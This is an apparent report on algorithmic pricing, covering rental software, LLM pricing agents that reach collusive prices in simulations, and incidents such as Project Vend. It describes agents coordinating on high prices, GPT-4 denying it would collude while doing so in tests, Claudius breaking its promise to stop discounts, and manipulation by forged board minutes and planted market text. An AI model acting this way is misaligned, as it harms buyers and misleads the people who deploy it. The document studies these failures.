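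Musolff found that price cycling was relatively rare, even among products where at least one seller used a repricing tool. The count is probably too low, because the detection method required four cycles in a row, each with at least seven consecutive price cuts, and so missed many irregular cycles. It also could not detect sellers whose tools match each other's prices. Two such sellers may quickly settle at the monopoly price, which looks like a steady competitive price unless the researcher knows their costs.

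The study's main weakness is that sellers chose when to switch these strategies on. A seller might start resetting because it expects its rivals to run out of stock, in which case prices would have risen anyway. The results also may not apply to all sellers. For about 4,000 offers with data on sales and costs, the price drop after adoption was much smaller and not statistically significant, and sales and profits declined. Musolff cautions that sellers who report their costs are unusually sophisticated.

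Other evidence from online retail is mixed. For a working paper described in the UCLA Anderson Review, doctoral candidate Eunsun Kim collected prices from large online retailers every couple of hours and found that Amazon was more likely to raise a price after a rival had done so. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, studied sellers who also bid for advertising slots. In their simulations, Q-learning algorithms sometimes coordinated on low advertising bids, which reduced sellers' costs and brought prices below the competitive level. This happened when searching took shoppers a lot of effort and they rarely looked past the first few results.

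Zhao and Berman then examined about two million Amazon products. Prices were lower where high search costs coincided with heavy use of algorithms, as their simulations predicted. But they inferred the use of algorithms from correlations between sellers' prices, which shared costs can also produce. Their result is a reason not to assume that coordination between algorithms hurts buyers when sellers compete on more than price.

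### Apartment rents in the United States

Large American landlords often set rents with shared pricing software. The biggest vendor, RealPage, settled a federal antitrust case in November 2025. Its software recommends a rent for each apartment, and building managers reportedly accept 80 to 90 per cent of the recommendations. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) studied rents and occupancy in the 50 largest metropolitan markets from 2005 to 2019. By 2019 their data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments. They used archived industry surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies used which software, and since when. About a quarter of the buildings had adopted pricing software by 2019, including those run by the 20 largest management companies.

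Software can raise rents in two quite different ways. It can react faster to the market, raising rents in a boom that a human manager would have been slow to notice. Or it can recommend the rents that earn the most for all its users together, as if they had one owner. Calder-Wang and Kim compared what each explanation predicts:

| Situation | If software only reacts faster | If software coordinates its users |
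|---|---|---|
| Recession | Users charge less than non-users and have fuller buildings | Users charge more and have emptier buildings |
| Boom | Users charge more and have emptier buildings | Users charge more and have emptier buildings |
| More neighbouring buildings adopt | Users' rents and occupancy move in the same direction | Users' rents rise and occupancy falls |

The two explanations make different predictions for a recession but not for a boom. Between 2008 and 2010, buildings that used the software lowered their rents and filled more apartments than comparable buildings without it. From 2014 to 2016, they had higher rents and more vacancies. So the software did help landlords follow the market, and tenants benefited during the recession.

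Coordination may also have raised rents. In neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy, which faster reactions alone would not produce. The share of buildings using the competing product had no significant effect, though one might expect both products to show the pattern if local conditions were pushing up rents for everybody. Calder-Wang and Kim do not treat this evidence as conclusive, because costs may have risen in the neighbourhoods where the software was spreading.

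The rent study's formal test relies on estimates of how tenants respond to rents. A landlord who raises the rent alone loses tenants to the building next door, but if all landlords raise rents together, tenants have fewer places to go. According to the Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024), which quotes typical values from an earlier version of the study, a 1 per cent rent increase reduces demand by 4.79 per cent if one building acts alone and by 1.93 per cent if all buildings act together. Software using the second figure would recommend much higher rents.

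For each building, Calder-Wang and Kim calculated the markup that would maximize its own profit and the markup that would maximize the combined profit of all users of its software. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives two estimates of the building's cost. If an explanation is correct, its estimated costs should be unrelated to factors that affect markups but not costs. Data from before 2017 fit joint profit better than individual profit for both of the main software products. The test found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different products. RealPage bought its main competitor in December 2017, and the result for the combined company was not significant, perhaps because it kept running the two systems separately.

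Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that the difference between the two markups averaged $25 per apartment per month in 2019. They put the total for about 4.2 million apartments at roughly $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month for that many apartments comes to $1.26 billion a year.

The White House published a much higher estimate in December 2024. According to the National Low Income Housing Coalition, a housing advocacy group, the White House put the cost at $70 a month for each apartment in a building that used the software, and more than $3.8 billion in 2023. The estimate comes from the Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), which set out to isolate the effect of coordination. It is not independent confirmation, because the Council took its figures for tenants' responses from Calder-Wang and Kim, estimated what coordination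 would cost given those responses, and did not separately test whether landlords had coordinated.

Other economists have asked why the $25 estimate is so small. A July 2026 PYMNTS article, drawing on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, points to the limited number of apartments. A nearly full building can't take in many tenants who leave a more expensive neighbour, so it is a weak competitor to begin with, and landlords gain little by agreeing not to compete.

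The test also relies on an assumption about how landlords would set rents if each pursued its own profit, and sharing data may change how they do so. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out that pooling information can alter prices even when every landlord acts alone, and they are developing a model to separate this effect from collusion. Until that model is finished, the rent study is good evidence that users of the same software priced as though they shared an interest, but weaker evidence about how this came about.

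### What happens when people can refuse the software?

Normann and colleagues let people choose whether to adopt pricing software, whereas field studies compare sellers who adopted it with sellers who didn't, and simulations usually assume that everyone has adopted it. They recruited 300 participants for a laboratory market in which two sellers offered an identical product at a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated buyers bought from the cheaper seller if the price was 4 or less. Each participant played five repeated games, with a 95 per cent chance after every round that the game would continue.

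The algorithm on offer had already learned through Q-learning to collude. It charged 4, the monopoly price, as long as both sellers had done so in the previous round. If the rival undercut it, it dropped its price to 1 and returned to 4 once both had charged 1. Participants knew it could raise their profits. One group had to set prices themselves, another could hand over all pricing to the algorithm for a whole game, and a third could get its recommendations and override them.

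Undercutting this algorithm lowers a seller's profit. Two sellers who both charge 4 earn 120 each per round. A seller who drops to 3 takes the whole market and earns 180, but earns only 30 in the punishment round that follows, for an average of 105 per round. Many participants still undercut the algorithm, or adopted it but overrode its advice.

Between 45 and 86 per cent of participants adopted the algorithm, depending on the group and the game. More adopted it when they could override it, but adoption fell in both groups as participants gained experience. In the first game, prices were highest in the group that could delegate completely. By the last game, prices were significantly lower in both groups with access to the algorithm than in the group without it, even though the algorithm colludes perfectly with its own copy.

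The result fits the German finding that a single adopter makes no difference to margins, and it suggests that simulations overstate the danger when sellers can ignore the software. But laboratory participants have little at stake and only a few hours of experience. A property manager who accepts at least four out of five recommendations behaves very differently from a participant who overrides the algorithm to win one round. Human control lowered prices in the experiment because people used it to compete, and a company that profits from high prices has no obvious reason to do the same.

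### The same prices from different software

None of the researchers who found higher prices in petrol or apartments could inspect the software. Those who studied German petrol stations do not know which product each station used. Two stations with the same vendor might be following one shared strategy, while two with different vendors might have reached high prices by reacting to each other. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of pricing software to distinguish these cases, which call for different responses.

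For rents, the uncertainty is about one calculation in the software. RealPage has said it uses pooled, anonymised data to estimate how tenants respond to price changes, but it is not publicly known whether the software then uses the response that a single building would face or the response that all its users would face together. Calder-Wang and Kim say they cannot explain how the coordination they infer arises, or judge whether it is legal. They suggest that a test like theirs could help justify an investigation in which the authorities obtain the algorithm.

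It is easier to tell what pricing software is meant to do when its rules are visible, as they are in Amazon repricing tools. One vendor, Informed, offers a "Smart Price Reset" that raises the price to its maximum when sales are usually lowest, "in order to help drive prices up." Another, SellerSnap, has a "Yo-Yo" rule whose example settings raise the price to the maximum for 20 minutes in every 180. Anyone who opened these settings could see their purpose. Software that learns its strategy has no such setting to inspect, and the field evidence on it consists almost entirely of the prices it produced.

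## Do language models set high prices, and what does it depend on?

Language-model agents often set high prices in simulated markets, and they reach those prices within a few hundred rounds, whereas Q-learning needs hundreds of thousands. Their prices vary widely with the model, its instructions, the market information it receives and the software its rivals use. A supervisor can read the agents' written instructions, but instructions that look harmless can lead to prices close to a monopolist's.

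### How a language-model agent sets a price

A language model keeps no memory from one request to the next. Each round, the deployer's software therefore sends it a fresh block of text, called the prompt, and the model answers with text that includes a price. In the set-up of Fish and colleagues, which several later studies copied, the prompt contains:

- a short instruction to maximise the seller's long-run profit;
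- the cost of one unit, and a price ceiling meant to discourage absurdly high prices;
- the results of the last 100 rounds, including every seller's prices and the agent's own sales and profits;
- the notes the agent wrote in the previous round, headed "plans" and "insights";
- a request to explain its reasoning, write new notes and then name a price.

The agents use their notes to carry ideas from one round to the next. An agent that writes "hold at 1.80 and see whether the competitor follows" will read that line before it chooses its next price. Fish and colleagues did not give the agents the formula for customer demand or any hint that the competitor was also software. The agents could not exchange messages, so each could influence the other only through its prices.

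### Two prompts, two price levels

In their main experiment, Fish and colleagues used the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learning, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92. They ran it in December 2023 and January 2024 with GPT-4, which had done best in a preliminary test of setting a monopolist's price. They compared two prompts, ran each one 21 times for 300 rounds per run, and measured prices over the last 50 rounds.

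Both prompts made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore many pricing strategies. One, here called the profit prompt, added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other, the sales prompt, allowed "risky or aggressive options" for gathering data and said that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars.

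Prices ended above the competitive level under both prompts. With the sales prompt, they averaged 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, and the profit gain was about 0.55. With the profit prompt, prices were much higher, and in some runs they exceeded the monopoly price. The two sellers' combined profit was then close to the most a monopolist could earn.

The wording of the prompt seems to have changed which considerations the agents used. In their plans, agents with the sales prompt wrote more about undercutting and exploring, while those with the profit prompt wrote more about holding prices steady. The sales prompt did not teach the agents anything new about demand, since agents with the profit prompt consistently answered yes when the researchers asked whether pricing below the competitor usually sells more.

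Prices also stayed high when demand was random, when products differed in quality, and when each seller had a different prompt. In the last case, the seller with the sales prompt charged less and earned more than its rival. The profit prompt is therefore profitable mainly when the competitor uses a similar one, as might well happen if both sellers copied a popular template.

### Does the agent act on what it writes?

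Agents with the profit prompt wrote about avoiding price wars more often than agents with the sales prompt. That alone doesn't show that the idea raised their prices, because a model's stated reasons can differ from whatever produced its answer. Fish and colleagues therefore edited the notes and watched what happened to the price, a method they call implantation:

1. They rewound a finished run to the start of one of rounds 2 to 13.
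2. They deleted one agent's notes and inserted a sentence from another run, such as advice to avoid drastic price drops that could start a price war.
3. They let the agent choose a price and compared it with the price it had originally set in that round.

Across 3,024 such trials, the inserted warning raised the price by 0.039 on average, which the researchers estimated was about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup (the gap between cost and the monopoly price). Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Deleting the old notes might have changed the price by itself, but the deletion was the same in both tests, so it cannot explain why prices rose in one and fell in the other.

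The warning had a larger effect on agents with the sales prompt (0.058) than on those with the profit prompt (0.020), perhaps because agents with the profit prompt were already avoiding price cuts. But both effects are small compared with the gap between the competitive price and the prices the agents charged, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars. Avoiding a price war is one cause of the high prices, but probably not the main one.

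The evidence that language-model agents punish each other is also weaker than it was for Q-learning. When a rival's price was 0.10 lower, an agent's price in the next round was on average about 0.01 lower with the profit prompt and 0.002 lower with the sales prompt. When Calvano and colleagues forced one Q-learning algorithm to undercut, its rival cut its own price from 1.78 to about 1.54. Fish and colleagues consider the language models' pattern consistent with a reward-punishment strategy, and averages over ordinary price changes may hide sharper reactions to a deliberate cut. Still, an average response of a tenth of the cut would deter few sellers from undercutting.

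### Newer models

GPT-4 is long out of date, so in February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using only the profit prompt. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. The average profit gain was about 0.43, well below GPT-4's near-monopoly profits with the same prompt but still far above the competitive level. They did not retest the sales prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 is as sensitive to wording as GPT-4 was.

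A small pilot in *Sticky Collusion* (2026) tested a more recent model, GPT-6-Luna, in the same market with the profit prompt. In three of five markets, both sellers settled on prices between a lower limit halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price and an upper limit 20 per cent above the monopoly price. In the other two, prices stayed above the monopoly price. Five markets of 30 rounds each are too few to estimate how often newer models set high prices, but the results give no sign that they have stopped doing so.

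### What the agent sees

The same kind of model can set very different prices depending on what information the deployer gives it. Bichler and colleagues compared two designs in a market where products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. A full-history agent, modelled on the one in Fish and colleagues, receives a round-by-round record of recent play, including the rival's prices, and sets one price each round. A summary agent receives only a summary of its own results. Every 25 or 50 rounds it returns a list of probabilities, such as a 70 per cent chance of one price and a 30 per cent chance of another, and the software draws prices from that list until the next update. The summary agent costs less to run because it needs far fewer requests to the model.

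When two full-history agents competed, prices stayed high and buyers kept 15 per cent of the total gains from trade. When two summary agents competed, prices fell to around the competitive level and buyers kept 95 per cent.

The two designs differ in several ways, so the researchers changed one feature at a time in a market with differentiated products, with five runs for each version. Asking a full-history agent for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices cut the excess over the competitive price by roughly half, as did replacing the full history with a summary. Doing both lowered prices further. With the complete summary design, updated every 50 rounds, prices exceeded the competitive level by only 13 per cent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Results varied a lot between runs, so these figures are rough,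 but the information given to the agent clearly mattered more than the form of its answer.

The agents' notes suggest why. When agents saw full histories and rival prices, 96 to 99 per cent of the notes discussed the opponent, for example by warning that it would respond to a price cut with its own. The share was only 3 to 6 per cent when agents saw summaries and rival prices were hidden. Those agents wrote about which of their own prices had sold well. If such an agent tries a high price and sells nothing, it is less likely to choose that price next time, and two such agents drive each other's prices down.

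However, hiding rival prices does not reliably restore competition. In one run, Bichler and colleagues paired a full-history agent with an agent that updated its probabilities every round and could not see its rival's prices. The full-history agent spent long periods near the highest price the market allowed. The other agent learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable, and raised its prices while staying below its rival's. Prices then rose and fell in cycles, well above the competitive level, and the agent with less information earned 71 per cent of the profit in the last 100 rounds.

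A full-history agent can also lead much simpler software to raise its prices. In another single run, its opponent followed a fixed rule that raised the price one step after a sale and lowered it one step after a round without sales. From the third round, the agent matched the rule's price. A tie split the customers, so the rule made a sale and raised its price, and the agent matched it again. By round 21 both were charging the maximum, and they stayed there. In contrast, an opponent that learned quickly from the agent's prices stayed one or two steps below them and took 71 per cent of the profit. After about 200 rounds, the agent stopped charging a high price.

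Sellers could have good reason to adopt either design. Summary agents earned 71 to 72 per cent of all profit over 2,000 rounds against four standard learning algorithms, mostly by undercutting rivals that were still experimenting. The first firms to adopt such an agent may therefore lower prices, but the effect on customers could change once competing firms adopt one too.

### Which differences between sellers bring prices down?

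Most of these experiments give both sellers the same agent, but real competitors will seldom match so closely. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested which differences matter. They started from the standard condition for a high price to last, δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N), where C, D and N are a seller's profits from cooperating, from undercutting and after cooperation has failed. They added the probability ρ that the rival notices an undercut, which changes the condition to

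δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N)).

If two sellers share a profit of 100, then C = 50, D = 100 and N = 0. In that case δ must be at least 0.5 if the rival always notices a price cut, 0.67 if it notices half the time, and 0.83 if it notices one time in five. The theory therefore predicts that high prices will fail if one seller is impatient or cannot see what the other charges.

The experiments used the same market as Fish and colleagues. The agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model that writes out its reasoning. The prompt stated the discount factor, which was 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for a short-sighted one that should care only about the current round. Each combination had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

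| Sellers | Price | Above 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | 1.47 | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| Patient agent and Q-learning, still learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Patient agent and Q-learning, no longer learning | 1.51 | 2% |
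| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 3% |

Differences in patience and in data cut the excess by more than half, as the theory suggests, but did not remove it. A difference in model size hardly mattered. The larger model held a steady price early on and the smaller one gradually followed it, although the pair took more than twice as long to settle as two large models did.

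The figures for larger markets make prices look more competitive than they were, because Keppo and colleagues compared them all with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, and in this market it is 1.33 with four and about 1.31 with five. Four agents charged about 23 per cent more than the competitive price for their market, and five about 15 per cent more. Three agents charged 2.00, exactly what a monopolist with three products would charge. The five-seller and Q-learning runs never settled, so their results are the lowest price on offer in the final round and may understate what a typical buyer paid.

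A repeat with GPT-5-mini, with five runs per combination, gives more reason to doubt that such collusion is fragile. Two patient agents charged 2.31, far above the monopoly price of 1.92. As with DeepSeek, differences between the agents lowered prices. The price fell to 2.00 when one agent was short-sighted and to 2.09 when only one could see the other's prices, but both were still above the monopoly price.

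### Who raises the price, and who profits?

Competing sellers may also buy agents built on models from different companies. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested four models in markets with four sellers: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each was its provider's cheapest model, run at its lowest reasoning setting. Lee tested 11 mixes: four markets with a single model, six with two sellers on each of two models, and one with all four models. Each mix had 20 runs of 200 rounds and used a shortened version of the profit prompt. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

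The table shows each model's average opening price across all the mixes, followed by the results when all four sellers used that model.

| Model | Opening price | Final price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.50 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Gemini | 3.00 | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek | 2.74 | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| GPT | 1.87 | 2.62 | −0.15 |

GPT's result was negative because its agents' prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers bought nothing, which hurt buyers and sellers alike. A supervisor who measured only profits would have mistaken this for a competitive market. Something similar happened in four of the 20 all-Gemini runs. Every seller stayed at its opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition, yet the agents described the result in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

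Mixing models did not lower profits in general. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached a profit gain of 0.92, the highest of all 11 mixes. Two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers reached 0.73, three times the gain in the all-DeepSeek market. Claude with DeepSeek reached 0.33. The market with all four models averaged 0.02, and half its runs ended near competitive profits. The pattern is only suggestive, because no difference between a two-model market and its single-model counterparts was statistically significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons.

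The opening rounds explain much of the pattern. Every Gemini agent opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude agent at exactly 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models almost stopped changing them. Markets with a Gemini agent started at higher prices and usually settled at higher ones. Markets with two or more GPT agents hardly ever settled, because those agents kept making small price changes and the others responded.

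Lee found that the model that kept prices high earned less than its rival. In the market shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini agents charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek agents 1.79. That small difference drew enough customers to give each DeepSeek seller extra profit equal to 28 per cent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. Across the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Similarly, in Musolff's model of Amazon repricing, the seller that resets the price upwards earns less than the rival that follows it.

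Once prices had settled, Gemini agents answered a new undercut with a price cut of their own only 22 per cent of the time. A rival that cut its price further could have exploited this, because a seller that drops to 1.50 while three others stay at the monopoly price raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per round. Prices therefore seem to have stayed high more because no agent undercut by much than because retaliation was a credible threat. More capable models might discover this opportunity and bring prices down, or they might find better ways to keep prices high.

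### Language models as advisers and rule-writers

A seller can also use a language model to help design a fixed pricing rule. Hillenbrand and colleagues tested this with 966 people, who played in pairs on a repricing dashboard the researchers had built. Each pair played five games of 50 rounds, with prices from 2 to 10 and a competitive price of 2. Participants could redesign their rules between games.

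| What participants saw | Average market price |
|---|---|
| The dashboard alone | 3.43 |
| A neutral language-model adviser | 3.52 |
| A warning about price wars | 4.13 |
| The warning and an adviser that reinforced it | 4.15 |
| The warning and a menu of three ready-made rules | 4.26 |
| The warning and a cooperative rule available in one click | 5.28 |

The neutral adviser made no significant difference, although 74 per cent of the people who had it used it. A short warning about price wars raised prices by 0.70, and an adviser that repeated the warning added almost nothing. In the implantation test, a sentence about price wars similarly raised the prices of GPT-4 agents.

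The one-click rule started at the top price and then matched the competitor. Much of its effect depended on both sellers being offered it. The increase was 1.85 when both sellers had the one-click option, but 0.63 when the researchers replayed participants' rules from the first game against those of people who had seen only the dashboard. A vendor that serves many competing sellers can therefore raise prices by suggesting the same rule to all of them, even if each is free to refuse it.

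The researchers then let language models design the rules, using the plain dashboard and an instruction to maximise their own profit. Llama 3.3, an older model without a reasoning mode, produced lower prices than people did. Models that reasoned at length before answering produced much higher prices, and GLM-5 with reasoning switched on had the highest average of any human or model group. The reasoning models mostly chose rules that start high and match the competitor's price, so a rival gains little by undercutting them. In 15 separate pairs where both sellers used a reasoning model, prices averaged 5.20, about the same as for people offered the one-click rule.

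More reasoning does not always have this effect. When Bichler and colleagues paired two GPT-5.6 Terra agents with different histories, both charged the maximum in almost every round with reasoning off. With moderate reasoning, one of them took 96 per cent of the profit, and the price fell slightly. Each result comes from a single run. But in the rule-design experiment, more capable models found a strategy that protects a high price from undercutting, which is a reason not to expect them to compete harder.

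### Why small changes have large effects

The deployer chooses the prompt's wording, the market data, the price limits and how often the agent acts. The agent's default behavior, such as its opening price and how it reacts to a price cut, comes from the model provider. With the prompt held fixed, profit gains across Lee's single-model markets ranged from −0.15 to 0.79. A model update by the provider can therefore change a seller's prices even if the deployer changes nothing.

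Small differences persist because each price becomes part of the history the agent reads before setting the next one. In Lee's experiment, profits in rounds 51 to 100 were a good predictor of profits a hundred rounds later. Whatever shapes the first few prices therefore has an unusually large effect. In the *Sticky Collusion* pilot, one of two agents that had settled on a high price was replaced, and the new agent opened near the price ceiling stated in its prompt. This disrupted the arrangement by pushing prices up. Claude also always opened at 2.50, the exact midpoint of the range its prompt allowed. A limit that a deployer adds as a safeguard may therefore influence which price the agent chooses.

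Instructions can also change prices much less or much more than expected. Fish and colleagues rewrote the sales prompt to say that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later, which in theory should make high prices harder to sustain. The average price barely changed, from 1.69 to 1.685, and the agents' plans became 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. Prices responded much more when Keppo and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so that agents placed no value on future profit. DeepSeek agents then priced at the competitive level, but GPT-5-mini agents went down to 1.05, barely above their cost of 1. A plain instruction to avoid collusion had almost the same effect on two GPT-5-mini agents that did value future profit. They charged 1.04, which wiped out nearly all their profit, so few sellers would keep the instruction.

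Asking a model whether it would collude is no substitute for testing the prices it sets. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead a seller into collusion if it helped set prices. It answered that it would not, and that such coordination is illegal and unethical. A careful seller could have received that assurance, written a prompt like the profit prompt in good faith, and still ended up charging close to the monopoly price.

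## When do automated sellers behave erratically?

Pricing agents can also charge so much that no one buys, or so little that the seller loses money on every sale. This tends to happen when an agent bases its price on other prices or on what customers ask for, and has no limits based on what the goods cost or what anyone would pay. These errors are easy to see when someone checks the prices, but sometimes that check comes too late.

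### A biology book for $23.7 million

In spring 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory at Berkeley tried to buy a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones. The cheaper new copy cost $1,730,045.91 (Eisen 2011, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*), and the other cost $2,198,177.95 (Gawker, *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*).

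Eisen kept checking the page and worked out what the sellers' software was doing. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684.

At that rate, a price doubles roughly every three rounds. The price of bordeebook's copy rose from $2,198,177.95 to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April in ten rounds. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97, again about 1.27 times profnath's price.

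The original starting price is unknown. Suppose bordeebook began at $134.97, the price it returned to afterwards. After n rounds its price is 134.97 × 1.2684ⁿ, which exceeds $23 million when

n > ln(23,000,000 / 134.97) / ln(1.2684) ≈ 50.7.

Starting at $134.97, the price therefore passes $23 million in round 51, after about seven weeks at one round a day. Starting at $35.54, the price of the cheapest used copy, it takes 57 rounds. From the higher starting price, it passes $1,000 in round 9, so the software could have kept raising it for six weeks after any sensible buyer had lost interest.

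Each rule makes sense by itself, but together they made the prices unstable. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than its only rival. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and would have had to buy one to fill an order, so it added a margin to profnath's price. Given profnath's multiplier, any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17 per cent would have raised both prices without limit, and a smaller one would have slowly lowered them towards zero.

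If Eisen is right, checking bordeebook's price against its cost would not have helped, because its cost was profnath's price, which was rising too. A fixed price ceiling would have stopped the climb.

### Everything for a penny

On 12 December 2014, between 7 and 8 pm, a fault in the repricing tool RepricerExpress cut the prices of goods on Amazon's British site to as little as 1p. The fault affected around 2,000 sellers and up to 75 million items, according to Business Insider's *Up To 75 Million Items Were Slashed To 1p* (2014), though the 75 million figure came from a competitor of RepricerExpress.

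One of the sellers, the video games retailer Go2Games, told Channel 4 News that it had shipped goods worth £10,990.78, for which customers had paid £146.59 (*Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch*, 2014). Another seller reported losing more than $30,000 overnight, according to Fortune (2014).

Fortune blamed the RepricerExpress fault on a self-reinforcing loop in the software. That is plausible, since tools that undercut each other will drive prices to almost nothing if their lower limits fail. But the company's chief executive said the day after the fault that it was still looking for the cause.

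The sellers bore the loss, at least at first. Amazon cancelled most of the orders and charged no fees on them, but said it could not cancel those it had already dispatched and charged to customers. It told the affected sellers to ask the software company about compensation, and Fortune reported that it was unclear how much they would get. Richard Lloyd, head of the consumer group Which?, told Channel 4 News that retailers don't usually have to honour an obvious pricing mistake, and that under some retailers' terms there is no contract until the goods leave the warehouse. Because dispatch was fast and automated, sellers lost money on the wrong prices before anyone could correct them.

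The fault did more damage because it struck on a Friday evening, when one company was at its Christmas party, according to Business Insider's *Amazon's Penny Pricing Glitch Nearly Ruined This Company*. At 11.08 pm, about three hours after the fault ended, RepricerExpress told customers that it was restoring their original prices. An earlier, similar fault at a repricing service in 2012 reportedly affected 100 merchants, according to EcommerceBytes. A fault in shared pricing software can affect thousands of sellers at once, whereas the fly-book loop involved only two.

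### A shop run by Claude

Language-model agents can make another kind of error because customers can talk to them. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, named Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack. They instructed it to make a profit.

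Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an AI agent that lost money running a shop used mostly by the company's employees. The biggest loss came from tungsten cubes. An employee asked for one as a joke, others followed, and the agent quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. It then bought a large batch and sold them for less than it had paid. Customers also talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. When an employee questioned offering a 25 per cent staff discount in a shop where "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees", the agent said it would stop using discount codes but resumed within days. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind.

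Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests. The company also blamed Claude's weak memory and lack of business tools.

An agent may be able to calculate its losses but not do so until after it has agreed to a bad deal. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a "Happy Hour" in which an agent running another of Andon's vending machines sold everything for $1, including special orders, and accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. After someone asked whether the offer was financially viable, the agent calculated that it had taken on costs of about $493,345 against revenue of $40. It asked Andon for guidance, and the orders never went through. Andon Labs found that reminding agents of their profit goal often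 helped.

### What changed in later versions

In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase (*Project Vend*, 2025), which used newer Claude models. The agent could now always see what it had paid for each item and could collect payment before placing an order, and it had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic made these changes together, so their separate effects are uncertain, but it considered the compulsory checks among the most effective.

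A second AI agent, which acted as the shop's chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after it was added, but refunds tripled, and it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper, and Anthropic concluded that the two agents shared many blind spots.

The improved shop handled honest customers better than dishonest ones. Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the system, and they twice persuaded the agent to cut every price to zero, the second time using forged board minutes, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The agent also bought a PlayStation 5 and gave it away, and it ended more than $1,000 in the red.

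Pricing agents can be manipulated through market data as well as by customers. In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) found in simulations that text planted in market data can distort a language-model agent's prices, and that the effect can spread to its rivals.

More recent results are mixed. In June 2026 Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson said the machine in Anthropic's office had done so well within six months that it had become "a bit boring" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*), though he has an obvious interest in saying so. About 25 *Fortune* journalists tested another Andon agent, which rejected a forged letter but lost track of several orders when too many requests came in at once. In Andon Labs' simulation *Vending-Bench 2*, current models finish a year of running a shop with thousands of dollars in the bank.

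Real shops are harder for agents to run. Andon opened a store in San Francisco where a Claude-based agent chooses the products and sets the prices. By September 2026, the store's funds had fallen from $100,000 to $60,000, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

In December 2026 Andon Labs published results for 15 online businesses that newer models had invented and run, each with $1,000 and 77 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 lost money, between $18 and $503 each, and they made 12 sales in total (Andon Labs, *Make Me a Million-Bench*). Three days is very little time to find customers, and they lost money mainly because almost nobody bought anything, which is a different problem from selling tungsten below cost.

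### Why erratic prices are easier to detect than collusion

In all these cases, the software lacked a fixed reference point. The fly-book sellers' tools based their prices only on each other's, and Claudius responded to whatever its customers wrote. Feedback then made the errors grow, because each book price became the basis for the next and each discount gave customers a reason to ask for another.

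Lack of supervision let the errors last, but it did not cause them. Andon Labs staff watched the vending machines closely, reading almost every exchange with customers and using other language models to scan the rest. This helps explain why the Cybertruck order did no lasting damage.

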